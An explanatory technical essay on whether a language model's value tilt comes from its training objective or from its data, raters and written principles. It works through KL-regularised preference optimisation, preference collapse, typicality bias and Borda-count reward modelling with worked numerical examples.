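# Whether the value tilt of AI models comes from training algorithms or from their data, raters and guidelines

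## Two claims about where a model's value tilt comes from

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which their developers have trained further to give answers people prefer. Users often ask them questions people disagree about, such as whether to take a job abroad or stay near an ageing parent. A model has a value tilt if its answers systematically favour some values over others, measured against a stated neutral point or population.

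Chalkidis (2025) argues in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what five companies disclose about their training, that current models show a clear Western ideological bias. As a hypothetical example of one part of such a bias, a model might recommend taking a job abroad in 80 of 100 answers, while people in its users' country are evenly split.

There are two explanations for a model's value tilt. The input claim attributes it to the current data, the current raters (the people who judge the model's answers) and the developer's written principles, so changing these would change the tilt. The structural claim attributes it to the training algorithm, which would favour certain kinds of values whatever the inputs. A developer who wants to remove the tilt needs to know which claim is right, because hiring new raters would waste money if the algorithm produced the same tilt again. *Claude's Constitution*,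 the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it intends for its Claude models, allows for both explanations. It warns that a model may acquire flawed values through "flawed value specifications or flawed training methods or both".

### How training proceeds

Training begins with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next word in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. Nobody marks the text as right or wrong. What the model learns about family or liberty depends on what people have written and what the developer chose to collect.

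A pretrained model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developer trains it to imitate example answers to prompts. These answers reflect the values of the people who write them and the values in the guidelines those writers follow. Chalkidis reports that, for Llama 2, Meta told its writers to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness wherever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer.

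Raters then make preference judgements. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, called candidate responses, and raters say which is better. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine candidates at a time. Anthropic's raters in 2022 chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn.

Raters cannot judge every answer a model gives, so the developer usually trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers in their place. It learns to score the answer a rater preferred above the one the rater rejected. The next stage receives only a single score for each answer, not the considerations the rater weighed.

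That stage is preference optimisation. With PPO (proximal policy optimisation) or GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. DPO (direct preference optimisation) and SimPO (simple preference optimisation) skip the reward model and train the model directly on the pairs of answers. Developers also combine the two approaches. For Qwen 2, Alibaba first ran DPO on a fixed set of pairs, then used a reward model to pick the best and worst of the model's new answers and ran DPO again on those.

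Training a model only for high scores can change it a great deal. Engineers therefore usually penalise departures from the reference model, a fixed copy of the model as it was before preference training. The weight of this penalty is called beta, and when beta is small, the scores influence training more than the penalty does. DPO's formula includes the penalty, while SimPO uses no reference model.

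Models now judge answers alongside human raters. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges or revises answers according to a written list of principles, and the results serve as training data much as human judgements would. Chalkidis describes a general move towards such model-generated data. A developer who works this way can change the principles by editing a text file. But the model that applies them is also an input, and editing the principles doesn't change that model's own leanings.

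### Who supplies the inputs today

Chalkidis looked for answers to the same ten questions in the published documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Most of the answers came from papers published in 2022 and 2023. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI used about forty contractors, 53% in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35 and nine in ten had a university degree. OpenAI selected them partly for how well their judgements agreed with its own researchers'. Anthropic's raters from the same year all lived in the United States, and 68% were white. Anthropic picked the most prolific workers, did not screen them for agreement, and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

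These two groups differ a great deal, which is a problem for a simple version of the input claim, that a model takes on the outlook of its raters' home countries. InstructGPT's raters were mostly Southeast Asian, but the bias Chalkidis describes is Western. A defender of the input claim can reply that raters who have passed a test of agreement with Californian researchers and work from their guidelines may be recording the researchers' values. Chalkidis takes this view himself, saying that raters have real discretion but that the guidelines and onboarding heavily bias how they use it. OpenAI's researchers openly described the preferences behind the study at the time as their own and, by proxy, their employer's.

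Less is known about the raters of later models. Chalkidis found no further information on OpenAI's raters from GPT-4 onwards. Anthropic has disclosed that several data-work platforms engage and manage the people who compare answers for it. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 without describing who made them, and by Llama 3 it reported that most of its training data came from models. For three of the six model families, the developer never stated who had chosen the objectives. Outsiders therefore know little about the present raters to whom the input claim refers.

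The written principles are far easier to inspect. Anthropic names Amanda Askell as the primary author of its constitution and says Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Several Claude models commented on drafts and in many cases supplied first-draft text, so trained models made a minor contribution to the inputs used to train their successors. Outside commenters included law professors, AI safety researchers, a Catholic priest and a bishop. Anthropic says the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior" and concedes that its ethical aims are "not fully neutral" across philosophical positions.

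OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, dated 29 October 2026. Its five organising values are now faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits within which application developers, and then their users, can steer the model. OpenAI has also withdrawn most of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that good style varies with language, culture and the individual user.

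Measuring OpenAI's models before and after it rewrote the Spec would be a poor test of the input claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old. CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* that OpenAI is also exploring new training methods to help its models internalise the principles. If its next models lean differently, the cause could be the text, the training or both.

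### The claims as counterfactuals

To keep the two causes separate, we write T(a, d) for the tilt of a model trained by algorithm a on inputs d. Today's observed tilt is T(a₀, d₀). We can now imagine two replacements.

- Keep the algorithm and bring in new texts, raters and principles, which gives T(a₀, d₁). On the input claim the tilt moves to match the new inputs. On the structural claim it stays roughly where it was.
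- Keep the inputs and bring in a new algorithm, which gives T(a₁, d₀). On the input claim little changes. On the structural claim the tilt shifts or disappears.

Neither replacement settles much on its own. A tilt that survives new raters may only mean that the new raters share the old ones' values, as two groups of young graduates might well do. Both claims can also be partly true. If an algorithm doubles any lean in its data, the data determine the direction of the tilt and the algorithm determines its size, so both replacements will show an effect.

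Chalkidis's version of the input claim is that the substance of what a model learns in this training depends far more on the choice of objectives and data than on the details of the optimisation algorithm. This is the premise of his survey. He reviewed documentation and did not test the effect of changing the algorithm, so the claim is best taken as a well-informed hypothesis.

The structural claim also needs splitting, because "certain kinds of values" can mean two things. A model with a content tilt favours particular values, such as individual freedom over family duty, while one with a distributional tilt favours values because of how common or widely accepted they are, whatever their content. Chalkidis raises an example of each, a Western bias and, separately, a "flattening effect" that could reduce cultural pluralism.

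Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the answer that favours freedom and 40% the answer that favours duty, and that the trained model gives the freedom answer 90% of the time. We then swap the preferred and rejected answers in every pair, which is called label reversal, and train again from the same starting point. The data now favour duty by 60 to 40. If the new model favours duty by 90 to 10, the algorithm has enlarged the majority in the data and shown no bias towards freedom. If the new model still favours freedom, something other than the labels is causing the tilt.

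The structural claim is therefore very strong when applied to content. The algorithms work on the probabilities of answers and on labels showing which answer won, and no term in their formulas stands for freedom or duty. An algorithm could favour freedom as such only if that value regularly occurred with something that affects the calculation, such as length. If the case for duty takes more words to make, a formula sensitive to length will treat the two values differently. This is possible, but anyone who claims it has to show it for each value. The distributional version requires only an algorithm that treats common and rare preferences unequally, as many ordinary procedures do.

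Even so, a lean towards widely held values and away from minority positions does not alone show that the algorithm is the cause, because the model may be following its developer's written guidelines. Anthropic writes that where full neutrality is unavailable it aims for judgements "that wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". Google's documentation for Gemini, which Chalkidis quotes, calls for neutral answers that rest on authoritative consensus, or for several perspectives where there is no consensus.

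### An older dispute about data and algorithms

Computer scientists argued over biased data and biased algorithms long before there were chatbots. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished pre-existing bias, which enters a system from society or its designers, from technical bias, which arises from technical constraints and design decisions. One of their examples of technical bias was software that schedules take-offs in alphabetical order by airline, which makes airlines late in the alphabet wait longer even if nobody involved is biased against them. They also described emergent bias, which appears only when a system is in use, for example when its users hold values that its designers did not anticipate.

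Under the input claim, the tilt is a pre-existing bias, while under the structural claim it is a technical bias. The structural claim about content would need a case like the alphabetical scheduler, where the rule has no stated preference but sorts by something regularly linked to which party loses.

With machine learning, attention shifted to data, because a system that learns from examples seems to get its faults from them. Sara Hooker objected in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), arguing that a model does more than reflect its dataset and that design choices can make a bias worse even when the data stay the same. Part of her evidence came from compression, in which engineers remove much of a trained network so that it is smaller and needs less computing power. Overall accuracy can stay almost unchanged while errors accumulate on the kinds of example that are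 rare in the data.

Her argument rules out the view that algorithms never matter, but it supports only the distributional version of the structural claim, because the damage falls on whatever is rare. Her argument also relies on tasks with correct answers, where errors on rare cases are easy to identify. Whether to leave an ageing parent has no agreed correct answer, so a study of values has to specify the population it uses to judge whether a minority view has been lost.

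### Choices that are hard to place

Some training decisions don't clearly belong to either the data or the algorithm. One workable way to sort them is to ask what would remain if a developer replaced only the raters and the written principles.

| Choice | What depends on it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Rating format | Whether raters can record a tie or a weak preference | Inputs, as part of how the data came about |
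| Rule for combining raters | How a disagreement becomes one score | Algorithm: it stays when the raters go |
| Choice of candidate responses | Which values a rater can vote for at all | Inputs, though a model usually writes them |
| Value of beta | How far the scores can pull the model from the reference model | Algorithm |
| Choice of starting model | Which leanings exist before preference training begins | A separate suspect |

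Developers differ in how they record raters' preferences and use them in training. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI encouraged its InstructGPT raters to record ties and then dropped the ties from training. Anthropic discarded the comparisons in which raters had expressed only the weakest preference. Meta recorded four degrees of preference for Llama 2 and trained the reward model to separate the scores further where the preference was stronger. The first two methods discard the judgments of raters who find both sides of a value conflict nearly equal, so the conflicts that people find hardest are the most likely to be left out of training.

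The rule for combining judgements can matter as much as the judgements. To check answers against the Model Spec, OpenAI has a grading model score each answer five times from 1 to 7 and takes the median, according to its alignment blog. This is evaluation rather than training, and all five scores come from one grader, but the same rule could be applied to scores from five people. If three of them give a 7 and two give a 1, the mean is 4.6 but the median is 7, as it would be without the two low scores. Whenever five people split between two scores, the median is the score that the larger group gave, whoever the people are.

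Raters can choose only among the responses they are shown. If both answers recommend the job abroad, a rater who would have stayed with the parent can choose only the better-written case for leaving. The candidate responses usually come from an earlier version of the model being trained, so that version's leanings affect which options raters have.

Beta does not favour any particular values, but a large beta preserves whatever the starting model already favoured. The starting model is therefore a third possible source of the tilt, alongside the algorithm and the raters. It is an input to preference training, because the developer could have begun from another model, but changing the raters and principles does not change it. Its leanings come from pretraining and SFT. Anthropic, for example, expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the human text in its training.

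Reward models also have starting points. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Meta started training Llama 2's reward models on public datasets that included Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Even if Meta had replaced all its own raters, the training data would still have included judgements from Anthropic's and OpenAI's raters.

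On a broad reading, all this favours the input claim, since people wrote the web pages and cast the votes. Whether the tilt comes from the pages or the votes still matters for the remedy, because new raters cost far less than a new pretraining run. It also affects how to interpret experiments. If an experimenter changes the raters and the tilt remains, that is the result the structural claim predicts, but the same result would occur if the tilt came from the starting model and not from the algorithm.

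## What the standard training objective does to a split preference

Suppose that, in preference training, the reward model reproduces the raters' votes exactly, the language model can take on any set of probabilities, and the algorithm finds the best possible solution. We can then calculate which answers the model will give. If they lean further than the raters did, or in another direction, the cause must lie in the training objective (the quantity the algorithm tries to maximise) or in the reference model, which is part of that objective.

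### The optimum and its log-odds form

In their standard form, PPO and GRPO maximise the following quantity for each prompt:

average reward − beta × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved. Let p(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the reference model gives it. The divergence is the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)) over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree on every answer and positive otherwise. With r(y) for the reward of answer y, the objective is

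Σ p(y) · [ r(y) − beta · ln( p(y) / q(y) ) ]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives the same quantity in another form:

−beta · Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / [ q(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) ] )

The terms q(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) do not usually add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a proper set of probabilities and changes the objective only by a constant. Apart from that constant, the objective is now minus beta times the KL divergence between the trained model and this new set of probabilities. It is highest when the divergence is zero, so the ideal trained model is

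p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) / Z

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues take this result from the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, which has the same optimum. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model. The derivation does not cover SimPO, which has no reference model.

For two answers A and B, Z cancels out:

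ln( p(A)/p(B) ) = ln( q(A)/q(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / beta

Training starts from the reference model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) between two answers and adds the reward gap divided by beta.

### A 60 to 40 split

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, which recommends the job abroad, to answer B, which recommends staying near the parent. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns votes into scores. It sets the odds that A wins a vote equal to exp(r(A) − r(B)), where r is an answer's reward. Here the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.405. The gap is the same whether 60% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, or every rater chooses A 60% of the time.

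The table shows how often the ideal model answers A, first when the reference model is split evenly between A and B, then when the reference model answers A only 20% of the time.

| Beta | Even reference | Even reference, labels reversed | Reference at 20% | Reference at 20%, labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 36% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 94% | 0.4% |

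If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and beta is 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split. At a beta of 0.1, the reward gap is multiplied by ten, so the odds for a 60% majority rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the tenth power), and the minority answer almost disappears. The earlier hypothetical model, which turned a 60% majority into 90% of answers, would need a beta of about 0.18.

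If the reference model gives A a probability of 20%, training with a beta of 1 raises it only to 27%. The model still recommends staying near the parent in most of its answers, even though most raters preferred A. The probability of A exceeds 50% only when beta is below about 0.29.

No single beta makes the two distortions cancel on every question. On this question they cancel at a beta of about 0.23, which gives A 60%. But if 80% of raters favour A on another question where the reference model also gives it 20%, the same beta gives A 99%.

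The effect of these beta values depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving beta. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a published beta alone how strongly a model enlarges majorities. Xiao and colleagues add that real reward models often overfit their training comparisons, in which case beta can correct the scale of the scores and need not distort anything.

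### Reversing the labels

Reversing the preference labels changes the sign of the reward gap between two answers. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model's log-odds change sign too. For example, with a beta of about 0.1, an answer favored in 60% of labels gets a 98% probability from the trained model. Reversing the labels changes those figures to 40% and 2%. The ideal objective therefore doesn't favor either answer for its content, but with a beta below 1 it enlarges the majority's share.

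If the reference model already favours one option, the results for the original and reversed labels are no longer symmetric. At a beta of 1, A gets 27% with the original labels and 14% with the reversed ones. An experimenter who saw only these two results might conclude that the algorithm disfavours the job abroad, although the model already leaned against it before preference training. In the ideal case, averaging the log-odds of the two runs cancels the reward gap and leaves the reference model's odds of 1 to 4. The runs at a beta of 0.1, where A gets 94% and 0.4%, average to the same odds.

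So far A and B have been single answers, but a model can recommend the job in many wordings. The log-odds formula holds for the whole group of answers on each side if the reward depends only on the recommendation, but it may not hold if the reward also varies with the wording. Suppose that every answer in favour of the job scores 0, while half the answers in favour of staying score 0.5 and half score −0.5. The average scores are equal, and the reference model recommends each option equally often. At a beta of 0.1, the ideal model still recommends staying almost 99% of the time, because the exponential raises high-scoring answers far more than it lowers low-scoring ones. Reversing the labels swaps the 0.5s and the −0.5s, so the model favours staying just as strongly.

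The objective would have the same effect on any recommendation whose answers got more uneven scores. It can therefore tilt a model indirectly, as a formula's sensitivity to length can, without being biased towards family duty itself.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a minority's preferences have almost no effect on the trained model. This is easiest to see without a penalty, when the model only maximises reward. If 51% of raters prefer A, A has a slightly higher reward, and the model gives A every time.

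The penalty prevents that outcome, but something close to it can still happen if beta is small or the reference model is lopsided. Xiao and colleagues calculate that with a beta of 0.1, any majority above 70% ends up with more than 99% of the answers. With a lopsided reference model, an answer that starts with a probability near zero needs a very large reward gap to recover. Both problems can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so Xiao and colleagues call the bias algorithmic rather than blaming poor data. Stopping training early reduces the effect but doesn't change the distribution that training moves toward. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family (the f-divergences) doesn't help either, because the result still depends on the reference model's probabilities.

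To test whether real reference models are lopsided, Xiao and colleagues took two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, generated two answers to each prompt and compared the answers' probabilities. The reference models very often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models divided it more evenly. Xiao and colleagues suspect that answer length causes this imbalance. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so a longer answer is usually far less probable than a shorter one.

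If they are right, the finding is weak evidence about values. Two answers that give the same advice can differ enormously in probability because one is three sentences longer. To find out whether a minority view has disappeared, a researcher has to add up the probabilities of all the answers that express it, which this experiment did not do.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, preference matching, replaces the penalty with a bonus of −ln p(y). Averaged over the model's answers, this bonus is the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)) and does not depend on a reference model or beta, so a 60 to 40 split among raters produces a 60 to 40 split in the answers, whatever model training starts from. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other bonus or penalty achieves this, except by adding terms that do not affect the optimum.

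The plain version of preference matching failed in practice because it works without the reference model, which also keeps the text readable. Nearly all possible token strings are nonsense, and preference matching gives each of them some probability. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity (higher when text is less predictable) was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. Llama-2-7B trained this way generated the claim that birds migrate south because the north has the climate that suits them best, and then repeated it.

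Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to answers to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. They trained both models with PPO on a public preference dataset of 112,000 examples and measured how far each model's probabilities for pairs of answers departed from the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 with beta at 1, and from 1.53 to 1.33 with beta at 0.1. For OPT-1.3B, the best result was a fall from 1.16 to 0.68.

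These gains were measured against the reward model's scores, with no people involved, although the abstract describes them as better alignment with human preferences. The answers also became less varied by the paper's own entropy measure (0.79 against 1.05 for Llama at a beta of 1) and more than twice as long. The same run also supports the concern about starting models. With the standard penalty, the trained Llama had hardly moved from its reference model (a KL divergence of 0.01), so most of its mismatch with the reward model was probably there from the start.

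### The dispute over lost diversity

Later work mostly concerns prompts with several good answers, such as a request for a joke or a problem with more than one valid solution. After training, models often give only a few of those answers, which researchers call mode collapse. Researchers disagree about whether the objective, the training process or the data causes it.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the objective's ideal solution is narrow under common settings, so even an algorithm that works perfectly will produce a narrow model. One reason is that the ideal solution weights each answer by the exponential of its reward divided by beta, which magnifies small differences in reward when beta is low. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low beta, and at that value even a split of 50.1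 to 49.9 among raters becomes about 98 to 2 in the answers.

Their other reason applies when two answers earn equal rewards. The reward gap is then zero, so the trained model keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers, however weak or strong the beta penalty is. An answer that starts at 20% against a rival's 80% stays at those odds. *SAGE* (2026), a study of training on tasks with checkable answers, describes the same effect as a systematic neglect of rare but correct solutions.

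GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of a good but rare answer until it becomes as probable as a common one. If the rare answer starts out a quarter as probable and beta is 0.1, it needs a bonus of 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. They report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules. For a value conflict, though, equal coverage differs from fair representation. If both answers count as good, the method would turn either a 60 to 40 split or a 95 to 5 split into 50 to 50, and somebody would have to decide which positions count as good.

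*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) starts from the same formula, with a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. As beta approaches zero, the ideal model drops the invalid answers and keeps the reference model's odds among the valid ones, so relaxing the penalty does not reduce diversity among them. Dymetman instead attributes the collapse to models that cannot represent this ideal exactly and only approximate it.

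His toy example has five possible answers, three of them valid. One candidate model gives valid answers 93% of the time, in nearly the ideal proportions. Another gives valid answers 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one of them. When beta is below about 0.06, the second candidate scores higher on the objective. The small gain in validity then outweighs the loss of variety, because the penalty is the only part of the objective that reflects that loss.

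Dymetman's reassurance about the ideal case depends on answers earning equal rewards, as two valid proofs of the same theorem might. When raters split 60 to 40 on a question about family duty, the rewards are unequal, and as beta approaches zero the ideal model ends up giving the majority's answer every time.

The learning process itself may add a bias. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) study a model that maximises average reward in small continuous steps. In their equation, the push an answer receives equals its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two good answers each have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 30% and 20%, and answers with a reward of 0 make up the other half, the average reward is 0.5 and the pushes are 0.15 and 0.10. The more common answer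 extends its lead although both are equally good, and that lead makes its next push larger still.

This collapse is a pure case of distributional tilt. Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable whatever the regularisation, but their theorem covers only average reward without a penalty. They themselves describe the KL penalty as opposing the collapse and needing careful tuning. Their correction divides each reward by the answer's current probability, so that the update towards an answer no longer scales with how probable it already is. On a small two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO settled mostly on one region, while the corrected version found all four and cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

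Researchers also disagree about how much the penalty's direction matters. The standard version, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute lost diversity to reverse KL, which lets a model concentrate on some probable answers and ignore others. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also argue that a better choice of divergence can preserve diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that either direction can have a narrow optimum, and that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more.

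Some results, however, credit the penalty with preserving diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents mode collapse. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the ideal trained model does too, since multiplying a positive number by an exponential never yields zero. The proof is correct, but any probability above zero meets its standard. An answer with a probability of 0.4% in the table above meets it, and a user could ask the question a hundred times without seeing that answer.

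The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also defends reverse KL because it helps a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning has to cover every example it is given, which can pull probability away from what the model learned earlier. Preference training uses the model's own answers, so it can shift one kind of answer without changing the rest. However, a model can keep its broad knowledge and still give a narrow range of answers to any one question. For example, it may be able to explain the arguments for family duty but hardly ever recommend it.

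### Raters' taste for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the lost diversity comes from the preference data, because raters favour text that feels familiar. They call this typicality bias, and cite psychology experiments which found that people like things they have encountered before and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read.

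They model the effect by splitting the reward in two. One part, t(y), is the answer's true quality. The other is alpha times the log of its probability under the reference model, which stands in for familiarity because that model learned from vast amounts of ordinary text:

r(y) = t(y) + alpha · ln q(y)

Substituting this into the optimum gives q(y) · exp(t(y)/beta) · exp((alpha/beta) · ln q(y)) before division by Z. The last factor is q(y) to the power alpha/beta, so the two powers of q combine:

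p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + alpha/beta) · exp(t(y)/beta)

The extra sharpening depends on the ratio of alpha, which comes from the raters, to beta, which the engineers choose. If raters have no preference for familiar text, alpha is zero and no choice of beta produces this effect, but if they have a slight preference, a small beta magnifies it. If two equally good answers start at 20% and 80%, an alpha of 0.57 and a beta of 1 reduce the rarer one to about 10%. With the same alpha and a beta of 0.1, it appears about once in 11,000 answers.

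*Verbalized Sampling* estimated the 0.57 from real ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper used 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness score. Raters found the more predictable answer in these pairs more helpful. The estimate of alpha was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure predictability and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

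These estimates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Zhang and colleagues measured predictability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and HelpSteer's scale may differ from a reward model's. The 10% and one-in-11,000 figures therefore illustrate the mechanism but do not predict any model's behaviour. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more predictable one may be better organised, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is not showing bias.

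If the typicality account is right, the 60 to 40 split in the example partly reflects how familiar each answer was to raters. With an alpha of 0.57, an answer that starts at 20% loses about 0.79 from its reward gap because it is less familiar. Raters who gave that answer 60% of their votes would have given it about 77% had both answers been equally familiar. The training objective still uses the 60%, because the labels don't record the effect of familiarity.

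In principle, reversing the labels would separate this taste for familiar text from the pull of the reference model. Training on reversed labels would reward unfamiliar text, and the exponent would become 1 − alpha/beta. If beta is below alpha, the exponent is negative, so the ideal model would favour text that is improbable under the reference model. If the lean came only from the penalty for departing from the reference model, reversing the labels would not change its direction.

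Zhang and colleagues propose a practical remedy that changes only the prompt, not the training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over a direct request and recovered 66.8% of the diversity the model had before alignment training. Much of the variety was therefore still in the model, but a direct request did not bring it out. The technique would work just as well if the objective had caused the narrowing, so its success does not favour the data explanation.

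*Verbalized Sampling* presents its account as an alternative to the algorithmic ones, but it also says that bias in the data makes the algorithmic causes worse. The formula supports the second, more modest claim, because even when alpha is zero, a small beta enlarges majorities and the reference model's odds persist.

Typicality bias comes from raters, so it falls under the input claim, but hiring new raters might not remove it. If the psychology is right, most people prefer familiar text, so new raters would too. However, raters who grew up with other books and newspapers may find different arguments familiar, and the model's lean would then shift. The HelpSteer test cannot show whether this happens, because it measured familiarity by the predictions of two language models and did not compare groups of raters.

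Model judges may also prefer familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that they favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training, the stages after pretraining, makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for such writing when it acts as a judge. Any such preference in a model judge therefore probably comes mostly from pretraining.

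## How one score is made from raters who disagree

With two possible answers, the gap between their scores reflects how the raters split. With three or more, there may be no set of scores that fits all the votes, so the reward model has to get some of them wrong. Which ones depends on how it learns, and this can determine which answer the model trained on its scores gives.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is a common example, because developers pool everyone's comparisons. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on votes from mostly well-off students. Most of these students prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the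 chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to afford college.

### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. This is also the order of the options' average win rates against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed list of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

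The result follows from the way the Bradley–Terry formula fits votes. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

Σ σ( r(a) − r(c) ) = Σ P(a beats c)

Both sums run over all the answers c on the list, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a reward gap into a predicted win rate. The left side rises with r(a), so an answer with more actual wins must get a higher score. The order of the scores does not depend on which rivals each answer beat.

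Suppose the question about the job abroad now has three possible answers: take the job (A), take it for a trial year (B), or stay near the parent (C). Suppose also that 60% of raters rank A first, B second and C third, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
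| B: trial year | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: stay | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average and gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If raters never see C, they compare only A and B, and A wins. Including C, which has no chance of winning, therefore changes the winner from A to B.

B comes first because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters rank A last. The rule has a distributional tilt, in that it favours options nearly everyone can accept over options that a majority loves and a minority rejects. It does not favour compromises as such, since C comes first when the labels are reversed.

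Siththaranjan and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small simulation where the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Every rater valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued an option at double its number and the rest valued it at zero, so its average value was still its number. The learned scores followed the Borda count, which ranks these contested options below the ones just under 0.8, even though raters value the contested options more on average.

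The result also depends on how often raters see each option. If the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently, B wins when C makes up more than a fifth of the candidate responses, and A wins when C makes up less. A model that rarely recommends staying near the parent when it writes the candidates can therefore tip the result towards taking the job, even if the raters and their opinions stay the same.

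Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like the trial year least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

The learned Borda order generally matches the order of average benefit if hidden context only adds random noise, with the same distribution for every answer. The two orders can differ, which can lead to a bad choice, when raters disagree more about some answers than about others, as they do about the job abroad.

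### Why majorities still grow

The reward model determines which option scores highest, and preference optimisation with a small beta then enlarges that option's share. When there are only two options, the highest-scoring one is the majority's choice, so its majority grows. When there are three, the reward model can score another option above the majority's choice. Fitting the votes on all three options here puts B's score about 0.31 above A's and 1.55 above C's. The reward model then predicts that B beats A in 58% of votes, although B actually wins 40%.

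Starting from a reference model that gives the available options equal probability, the ideal trained model would answer as follows.

| Beta | Options raters compare | A: take the job | B: trial year | C: stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 60% | 40% | – |
| 1 | A, B and C | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 0.1 | A and B | 98% | 2% | – |
| 0.1 | A, B and C | 5% | 95% | under 0.1% |

At a beta of 0.1, the model recommends the job nearly every time. Adding an option that it almost never chooses makes it recommend the trial year nearly every time instead. Preference matching, Xiao and colleagues' replacement for the usual penalty, would not prevent this switch, because it would reproduce the reward model's scores, including their error about A and B. The second row shows the shares it would give.

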